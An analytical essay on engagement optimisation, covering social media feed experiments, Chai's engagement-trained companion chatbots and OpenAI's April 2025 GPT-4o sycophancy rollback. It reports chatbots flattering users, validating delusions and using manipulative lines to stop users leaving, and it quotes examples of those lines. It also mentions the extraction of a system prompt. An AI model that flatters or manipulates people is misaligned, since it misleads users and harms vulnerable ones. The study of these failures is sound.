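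The Washington Post reported that Facebook began counting an angry emoji as five likes in 2017, then cut its weight in stages to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material but used Facebook as much as before, so the company could have dropped the weight earlier without losing activity.

In 2020, Facebook staff suggested removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing. The company did so for posts about politics and health, but a manager reported that Zuckerberg was unwilling to go further, and that the company would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was Facebook's score for meaningful social interactions. Facebook was limiting proposals meant to improve users' well-being to protect a score that began as a stand-in for it.

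### The "bad for the world" experiment

Later in 2020 Facebook's staff ran into the same limit in different work. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) described that work using internal documents. The company had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and users were more likely to rate posts that reached many people as bad. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and moved those posts down the feed.

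The objectionable posts became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company calls each visit a *session*, and executives watch the number closely. The team wrote that the results were good apart from the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The team then tested demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, sessions and time spent held steady, and the company approved this version.

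Facebook therefore seems to have treated visits as a constraint. The team looked for the best cut in bad posts that would not reduce visits, whereas a plain trade-off would have allowed a small loss of visits for a large enough cut. Roose and colleagues don't say how far sessions fell in the first experiment, and one approved compromise can't prove that nobody would ever have accepted a loss.

Facebook's survival seems unlikely to have been at stake. It made a profit of about $29 billion in 2020, which gave it slack that few companies have ever had. Its managers could also change the feed quickly. Days after the American election that November, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight in the feed to a secret score for the quality of news publishers, which made CNN and NPR more visible and reduced the visibility of fiercely partisan pages. When some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed",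 Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, replied that the company had never planned to make it permanent.

Rosen denied that Facebook had shelved two other safety tools because they reduced usage. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, said the company never changed the News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. That may well be true, but a drop in time spent could still have been enough to block a change.

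### What Twitter users said they wanted

A drop in visits might mean that Facebook had taken away something people enjoyed. Economists often treat people's actions as better evidence of what they want than their words, and on that view a feed that raises engagement gives users what they want. Milli and colleagues tested this view on Twitter without needing the company's help.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through a site for paid online tasks. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order, without knowing which set each tweet came from. They answered questions about each tweet, including whether its author was angry, whether it attacked the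 other political side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

According to an earlier version of the paper, 62% of the political tweets that the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set. Hostility to the other side appeared in 46%, compared with 38%. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets. Across all topics, they preferred the algorithm's choices by only 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. In Twitter's own A/B tests, however, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the site.

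The effects are modest, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Participants also judged tweets one at a time in a survey, unlike in ordinary scrolling. Still, the researchers compared tweets that each participant would actually have seen with tweets from accounts that person had chosen to follow, so a preference for angry accounts can't explain the gap.

Asking people what they want has its own drawbacks. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether that person said they wanted to see them. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common.

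Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held, such as caring, tradition and achievement, with the values expressed in posts. The users' values agreed fairly well with those in posts from accounts they followed, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was −0.15 for posts that X's algorithm promoted.

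Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the mismatch between users' values and the posts X promotes. People mostly like and repost things that match their values, but they also reply in order to argue, and X has weighted predicted replies up to 27 times as heavily as predicted likes. A user who replies to argue would then see more of the posts she argues with, and argue more. This explanation fits the data but has not yet been tested directly, and the records of individual engagement came from only 149 people. The mismatch was also much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, whose values slightly matched the promoted posts in a repeat of the study.

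Showing people fewer hostile posts seems to reduce engagement. The Decoder described an experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. Those who saw fewer of these posts spent slightly less time on the site and liked fewer posts.

### The companies' defence

Platforms argue that ranking helps people find what they care about, and a leaked Facebook experiment supports them. In February 2018 a researcher switched off nearly all of the News Feed's ranking for a group of users. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that the group had a worse experience but Facebook made more money. The extra revenue probably came from people scrolling past more advertisements while looking for something interesting. Facebook kept the ranking, as one would expect if its managers cared about whether users would still be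 there in five years and not only about this month's revenue.

Defenders of these feeds also argue that feeds barely change what people think. In experiments that outside academics ran with Meta around the 2020 American election, some consenting users got a chronological feed and others saw less from like-minded sources. This greatly changed what they saw but had "no substantive effect on political polarization", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* found the results consistent with earlier research, though not in a way that Meta might like.

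These experiments ran for three months at most, and everyone outside the test groups kept the ordinary feed, so publishers had no reason to write differently for the few thousand people in them. If the main harm came from parties and newspapers adapting to the feed, as the Polish party claimed to have done, an experiment on individual readers would not detect it.

Other studies did find effects. In an experiment by Allcott (2019), people who left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections became less polarised and somewhat happier, but knew less about the news. They also used Facebook less and valued it less once they were free to return, which is a problem for treating time spent as a measure of what people want. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) summarises a study of nearly 5,000 users, which found that switching on X's algorithm may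 move opinions in a conservative direction, and that the shift lasted after people went back to a chronological feed. The effect on political opinions seems to depend on the platform and the period, and is usually small over a few months. These effects on opinion are weak evidence about whether people want what their feeds show them.

### The verdicts of 2026

Courts in the United States have begun to hold companies liable for engagement-driven design. On 25 March 2026, one day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, as Common Dreams reported in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The jury awarded $6 million over designs that kept users hooked. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies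 were appealing by July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

The litigation also brought out internal documents. In November 2025, Reuters reported on filings by American school districts suing several platforms. According to the filings, a 2020 Meta study found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the research. The districts also alleged that Meta had held back tests of safety features for young people for fear of hurting growth. Meta answered that the study's method was flawed and that the plaintiffs had picked misleading quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these passages, so the passages reveal less about how often Meta made the opposite choice.

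The award equals about twenty minutes of Meta's 2024 revenue and would not by itself lead any company to change its ranking weights. But the Los Angeles case was a *bellwether*, a trial that lawyers use to estimate what many similar claims are worth. A thousand such awards would total $6 billion. If the appeals fail, the designs that hold people longest could become less profitable, and the companies might change them for that reason alone.

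Some critics of Meta also dislike the verdicts. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) accused the company of putting growth before safety but warned readers about the verdicts they were cheering. A common objection to such cases is that endless scrolling harms nobody unless the posts are harmful, and American law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

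### From feeds to chatbots

Chatbot developers weight training signals in almost the same way that social media platforms weight ranking signals, and plentiful signals tend to crowd out careful ones in both cases. Platforms have billions of clicks and few survey answers, while chatbot developers have far more records of which users came back than of which users were better off. OpenAI also later had to weigh safety against usage in a launch decision, much as Facebook's team did.

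A feed, however, can only choose among posts that somebody has written. If nobody has posted anything flattering about a user's business plan, the feed can't show her such a post, whatever its weights. A chatbot writes flattery about her plan on request. Training shapes how the chatbot behaves in every conversation, so the developer can't attribute its words to another author, which matters in the lawsuits over chatbots.

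Mistakes are also harder to find and undo in a chatbot than in a feed. A feed's engineers can look up how much weight the ranking system gives to replies, lower it and see the effect within days. In a chatbot, reinforcement learning spreads the influence of each reward signal across billions of parameters, where nobody can look it up. A developer that decides a signal had the wrong weight usually has to retrain the model or go back to an older version.

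Many chatbots also make money differently from social media feeds. An extra hour on Facebook means more advertisements, so it raises revenue almost directly. Many chatbots charge a flat monthly fee, and each answer uses computing power. If an answer costs one cent, a subscriber who pays $20 and sends 300 messages a month leaves the developer $17, while one who sends 1,500 leaves $5. The developer wants subscribers to renew, but has some reason to prefer short conversations. Developers have more reason to encourage long conversations if they sell advertising, charge by the message or need impressive usage figures to show investors.

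## Companion chatbots trained to prolong conversations

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or fictional characters. They earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so they gain from long conversations and frequent visits. Staff at one of them, Chai, published an account of how they trained its chatbots to increase both.

### Chai's reward for engagement

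Chai had millions of daily users in 2023, according to its developer, Chai Research. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), company researchers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues called engagement and entertainment "the critical property to optimise" in a social chatbot. They started with a version of GPT-J, a free language model with 6 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary conversation had made the answers bland.

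Developers often pay people to rank a model's answers. Irvine and colleagues thought this too slow and expensive, so they took their labels from what users did in the app. The simplest label counted a response as good if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. If that number is two, the first eight responses in a conversation of ten count as good and the last two as bad. Another label came from the button that asks for a different reply, since a user who presses it presumably disliked the first one. The app also asked users to rate 5% of responses from one to four stars, but 84% of the ratings were four stars, so they did little to separate good responses from bad ones.

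The researchers then trained a *reward model*, a small second model that predicts a label for any new response. The chatbot itself stayed the same, but it now drafted four replies to each user message, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score.

Choosing among drafts can change what users see. Suppose one draft in ten ends on a cliffhanger and the reward model that picks the reply always scores cliffhangers highest. With four drafts to choose from, 34% of replies would end on a cliffhanger (1 − 0.9⁴). With sixteen, 81% would. In Chai's tests, sixteen drafts made conversations 14% longer than four did. But doubling the drafts doubled the computing cost, and a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so the company stayed with four.

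The researchers ran A/B tests of the chatbot with and without a reward model, usually for twelve hours, and compared the average number of messages a user sent per session. They then tested the most promising versions on groups of at least 10,000 new users and counted how many were still active after thirty days. The table shows the results of one thirty-day test, relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

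| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10 of every 100 new users would normally still be using the chatbot after a month, 13 would remain with the combined reward. The reward that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. People may keep typing because they enjoy the conversation or because they are trying to get a sensible answer, and whether they request another reply probably helps to distinguish the two.

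The paper's abstract reports a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in the body is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a chatbot with different fine-tuning. The paper also contains unfilled placeholders, such as a result given as "X%", so the direction of these findings is more reliable than their exact size.

The continuation label favors replies that keep a user from ending the conversation. If a user writes that she is going to bed and the chatbot wishes her good night, she leaves, and the reply is labeled bad. If the chatbot instead says it has a secret to tell her and she asks what it is, the reply is labeled good. Meta's training on hearts had the opposite effect, since people leave hearts when they say goodbye.

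Chai Research continued in the same direction with *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which called user engagement "the main objective function" and measured it by the average time a visitor spent. The researchers tested a system that picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. Over thirty days, users spent more time with this system than with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and more of them returned. It also used about a twentieth of the computing per reply.

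### Companion apps by 2026

Companion apps took in $150 million through mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Larger developers have also entered the market, including Elon Musk's xAI, whose chatbot Grok has companion characters.

Chai has grown quickly. The timeline in Chai Research's *Strategic Round II* credits the reward model of March 2023 with a "huge boost" in the share of users still on the app after thirty days. The company's press releases put its annualised revenue at $70 million in February (CHAI, 2026) and $100 million in July. The company also described software that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. These sources do not give its costs or profits.

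Character.AI, a better-known rival, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes its court filings, which described a "large and engaged user base" and an inability to generate enough cash. PYMNTS reported that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue was a little over $5.3 million.

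On 2 December, Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won the app, the brand and the AI models. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), the deal included 21 million accounts and the cash part of the bid was $24.7 million, or a little over a dollar per account.

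Computing was not the only problem. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) that several families had sued after their children harmed themselves or died by suicide. McKim's *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (2026) describes how Google had also hired away the company's founders and licensed its technology. Still, the bankruptcy is evidence against the idea that the most engaging product wins. Engagement helps a company survive only if a conversation earns more than it costs, and a firm with small, cheap models can probably afford far more conversation than a firm with large ones.

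### How companions answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion chatbot as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of the longest conversations. The company can therefore tell when these users are about to leave.

The researchers tested how six of the apps responded to 200 farewells each, 1,200 in all. A language model played the user, although the abstract calls the farewells real. It exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a scripted line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

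The share of replies judged manipulative was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The paper reports the average for these five apps, 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

Chai's low share counts against the expectation that rewarding continued conversation leads chatbots to pressure users not to leave. However, the company may have changed its reward by 2025. Its most successful reward in 2023 also penalised replies that made users ask for another, which may have removed some of the worst lines. This kind of test also cannot establish why an app produced a particular reply. Many of the chatbots play characters, and possessive lovers who grab someone by the arm are common in romantic fiction, so a model could have learned such a line from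 novels without any reward for retention.

The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments. In one, 1,161 American adults talked for fifteen minutes to a companion called Jessie, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or with one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an invented app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to complain about it to others.

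| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to leave the app | Intention to complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
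| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

The paper's headline figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages sent after the curiosity line. The baseline was low, at about one message for every four neutral goodbyes. Time spent rose sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. Participants were paid for the session, so they may have been more patient than someone who wants to go to sleep.

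Curiosity explained why people responded to the promise of one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other lines. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one who had just been told they could not go offered to talk again after eight in the evening. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity line worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen. It raised curiosity by about 15 points or more out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged.

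Irvine and colleagues assumed that users who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer. But people can talk for longer without enjoying it more, at least when they are saying goodbye.

Grabbing and pleading made people much more inclined to leave the app and complain, but the curiosity line, which worked best, did not measurably affect either inclination. These are the stated intentions of people who read about an imaginary app, and actual users might behave differently. But the pattern suggests that a company watching its retention figures would learn to drop grabbing and pleading and would see no sign of a problem with the curiosity line.

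The apps' most common tactic when users said goodbye, telling them that they were leaving too soon, was one of the two weakest in the experiment. A company that had deliberately tuned its replies to goodbyes would probably have done better.

### Replika and OpenAI

People in the AI industry argued about companion chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, the companion app Replika was using a language model that OpenAI made available to outside developers. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the dispute that followed, based on interviews with current and former OpenAI employees.

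Many users fell in love with their Replika companions, according to Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, and sexual conversations were common. Use of the app grew rapidly during the pandemic. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distressed users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

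In memos and on Slack, OpenAI's staff argued about emotional manipulation. Krueger and others thought that supplying Replika was risky, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger later said that training chatbots to keep people coming back had been risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

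However, the ban dealt with sex, while Krueger had warned about dependence, so a developer could have obeyed the new rule and still built a companion that made users feel guilty for leaving. Replika also survived the split, and was still one of the most downloaded companion apps when De Freitas and colleagues tested it in 2025. OpenAI could refuse a customer at little cost because it did not yet have a mass-market chatbot of its own. Its refusal affected what users could get much less than what OpenAI would supply.

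### The case for companions

The main defence of these apps is that they relieve loneliness, and some evidence supports this. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research, also led by De Freitas, which found that talking to an AI companion can make people less lonely, largely because they feel heard. Their analysis of farewells used 2,198 conversations from that research, in which 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for fifteen minutes a day for a week.

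The participants in those conversations spent a fixed fifteen minutes with a companion that researchers had built. Their relief is a good reason to let people have companions, but a weaker reason to reward a companion for the length of its conversations, because the researchers had no need to keep anyone talking past the fifteen minutes.

Evidence over longer periods is less encouraging. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unhappy people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes.

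### What the market paid for

Chai's staff chose which behaviour to reward, how many drafts to score and which figures to watch, and the chatbot did roughly what they wanted. They also had more than one profitable reward to choose from. Penalising unwanted replies improved thirty-day retention more than rewarding long conversations did, so a company that cared only about keeping its customers had a reason to favour user satisfaction over conversation length.

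The case is therefore good evidence that commercial aims can enter training directly, but not that they must, since Chai's staff wanted engagement anyway. Market selection could also work earlier, when people decide which companies to found. People who think engagement is a good goal are more likely to start companion apps, while those who dislike it may build something else. The market would then fill with engagement-driven chatbots even if no developer had compromised their principles.

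Flourish comes closest to being a companion app without an engagement objective. It is a public benefit corporation, an American company with a stated duty to the public as well as to its shareholders, and it sold no premium extras when De Freitas and colleagues tested it. Their data cover 20,810 Flourish conversations in a year, while Chai was reporting millions of users a day. But Flourish offers wellbeing support and Chai offers entertainment, so the difference in size can't be attributed to how the apps handle goodbyes.

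## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had started to flatter people absurdly. OpenAI had published rules against flattery by its models, so this episode is a better test of whether a developer gets the behaviour it asks for than the case of Chai, whose staff wanted long conversations and rewarded them.

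OpenAI wrote two accounts of what happened, and reporters from the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal later interviewed people who had worked on the model. The accounts agree on most of the events but differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff saw the problem before the launch.

### Training on users' choices

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on its users' preferences from the start. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) linked the model's flattery to this kind of feedback. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of that Wall Street Journal article, described the method. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed someone two answers to the same question and recorded which one they preferred, and OpenAI used these choices in post-training. Staff called this "local user preference optimization",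 or LUPO.

A developer learns more from a user's choice between two answers than from a lone thumbs-up, because the choice also shows which answer the user liked less. But people probably choose quickly. Someone comparing two replies about a sore knee can see at once which is kinder and easier to read, but may not know which is medically right.

Early versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on these user signals barely improved on its internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and pick one. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that relying too heavily on the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them for later updates.

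Users' preferences also influenced which versions OpenAI released. In August 2024, OpenAI announced in its release notes an update that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer". It said it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed, but was still researching how to measure such changes in detail.

Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He recalled colleagues asking why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

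### Version HH

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. They wanted gains in science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition, and they had been working on the model's memory of past conversations. Staff kept the handful of versions that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests on those. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

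HH also had to pass a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's *postmortem*, the longer of its two accounts of what went wrong, was vaguer. OpenAI admitted that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The newspaper's account and OpenAI's could both be true if staff used the word on Slack but not in their test reports. The newspaper does not date the Slack channel exactly, and some of its sources were anonymous. Still, a tester who complains that a model praises people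 too much is describing sycophancy, even if the test report calls it a problem with tone.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back HH, which had done well in the A/B tests and offline evaluations, because of a few people's impressions. It launched the model because the trial users liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". Turley was overseeing the update, but neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries say who gave final approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, listed who approved the launch among its open questions.

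None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as a model mirroring its user or a user relying on it emotionally, but had not yet made that research part of its release process.

Two weeks before the launch, OpenAI (2025) had published a version of its Model Spec with a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". The section tells the assistant to act as a sounding board, not a sponge that hands out praise. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that lacks the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. Praising the poem without mentioning the pattern is a violation. An acceptable answer praises particular details, then suggests an improvement and points out the missing pattern. These rules were clear enough to test before launch, for example by sending a candidate model a hundred flawed poems and counting how often it mentioned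 the flaws.

### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In its release notes, OpenAI described "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. The chief executive, Sam Altman, said on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business, and ChatGPT said it had potential. According to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, another asked whether he was one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and the chatbot told him he might be closer to that than he realised. Georgetown Law collected more worrying reports, including one in which ChatGPT congratulated a user for speaking his truth after he claimed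 to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls.

Many of these people were baiting the chatbot, so their screenshots are weak evidence that HH harmed anyone, but good evidence of what it would tell someone who wrote the same things sincerely. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

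By Sunday OpenAI had decided to drop HH, and late that night it changed the system prompt. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported the old and new wording, which a hacker called Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user and "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

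Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. The old wording does sound like an invitation to flatter, but if the prompt had been the whole cause, the company could have edited it and kept the updated model. Instead, it began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday afternoon Altman posted that free users had the older version and that paying users would "hopefully" have it later that day, as Fortune reported.

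### How a new reward outweighed an old one

On Monday the teams that worked on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong. They reviewed how HH had been made and concluded that its training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

OpenAI's postmortem is more detailed and more cautious. HH combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. One was the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not describe that signal or publish any reward weights.

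An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and each answer's total score is its quality plus w times its predicted user feedback. The candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for feedback, and the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. When w is 0.5, the candid answer totals 1.0 and the flattering one 0.95. Raising w to 1 changes the totals to 1.2 and 1.4. The flattering answer scores higher whenever w is above 0.6.

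Where the order changes depends on the question. The next table keeps the feedback scores at 0.4 for candour and 0.9 for flattery and varies only the quality scores.

| User's request | Quality, candid | Quality, flattering | Flattery wins when w is above | Winner at w = 0.5 | Winner at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check my proof | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 | Candid | Candid |
| Judge my business plan | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Candid | Flattering |
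| Tell me what you think of my poem | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Flattering | Flattering |

If something like this happened in HH, doubling the weight on feedback would have barely affected how the model did mathematics but would have changed how it talked about people's plans. That would be consistent with the good results on offline evaluations, many of which covered subjects such as mathematics and coding. But OpenAI also ran offline tests of personality, and those did not detect the problem.

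The same sum can explain why testing each change separately was not enough. In the business plan example, two changes might each add a signal, with a weight of 0.4, that gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering answer 0.9. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.96 to 0.86. A team that tested the changes one at a time would therefore approve both, even though together they make the flattering answer score higher, 1.22 to 1.12.

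Meta's researchers measured this kind of effect when they raised the weight on predicted hearts and found that average helpfulness fell. OpenAI published no comparable figures, so its diagnosis remains plausible but unconfirmed, though it had the best access to the evidence. In its first statement, on 29 April, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it taught its models, but three days later it said the update had added this signal. Perhaps OpenAI had used the ratings less directly before, but it did not say so.

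HH's success in the A/B tests was also not fully independent of its training. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on which answers users preferred, added a signal for which answers they rated well, and then asked users whether they liked the result. A high score therefore mostly showed that the training had worked. One person who had worked on the model described the training as teaching it to have the same preferences as users, so that it could "max out the score". If people's snap judgements favour flattery, the training and the test both reward it.

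A user who came back the next day for more encouragement in a bad idea would also have counted in HH's favour. OpenAI partly recognised this problem in its first statement, which said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A reward based on long-term satisfaction might avoid the worst of the problem, but users can still be satisfied with responses that don't serve them well.

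### The version that came back

The rollback restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. When that version came out, Willison (2025) noted that it had taken second place in LM Arena's public comparisons, behind Google's Gemini 2.5.

OpenAI told users that the restored model, GG, was more balanced. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. To Vima also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. An older version might have flattered people less, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people.

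The trouble had started before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical essay on the LessWrong forum, also argued that the chatbot had been reinforcing people's delusions for some time before HH made things much worse.

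GG, the version OpenAI restored, also flattered users, but less conspicuously. It did not draw the public mockery that the withdrawn update had, and it stayed in place until August. OpenAI had a technical reason to keep it, so keeping it does not prove that engagement decided the matter. But the rollback went only as far as the last version the public had tolerated.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality, based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, offer some updates to volunteers first, and explain even small updates and their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in feedback and let users choose among several personalities.

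OpenAI did some of this. By August 2025 it was publishing sycophancy scores for GPT-5, from fixed prompts and from live traffic. It also told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful, and it declared an internal "code orange" that spring to put more staff on the problem. Its release notes for 12 May recorded even a subtle change to the instructions for calling an image tool.

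Outsiders have less evidence about whether OpenAI is keeping its most important promise. If it blocks a popular candidate model because its testers dislike it, the public will probably never hear about the model. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent checks of them. By December, during a push to win back ground from Google, Altman was telling staff to make "better use of user signals". His instruction didn't break any of the promises, since OpenAI had never offered to stop training on feedback, but the company was still interested in such data after the April episode.

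### Whether the launch was a measurement error

The episode could be read sympathetically as a failure of testing. OpenAI didn't want a model that flattered users. It had a written rule against flattery but no test for it, and the tests it did have came out well. After the release, staff found the problem within a weekend, patched the model on Sunday and had mostly withdrawn it by Tuesday. They did so even though HH had done better than the other candidate versions at bringing users back each day. A company that cared only about that would have tried to keep it.

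The rollback is evidence against the view that competition leaves developers no real choice of objective. ChatGPT's weekly users had grown to more than 800 million by December, so dropping HH, the April update, didn't ruin OpenAI. But the rollback doesn't show how OpenAI would do without flattery, because GG, the version it restored, also flattered users.

The missing test, however, wasn't hard to build. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argued that the company should certainly have had tests for sycophancy, but also asked what they would have shown. OpenAI might have tracked sycophancy without letting it stop a launch, as it did with hallucination. In that case, management would have noticed a poor score in April and overruled it, as it did the testers'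 doubts.

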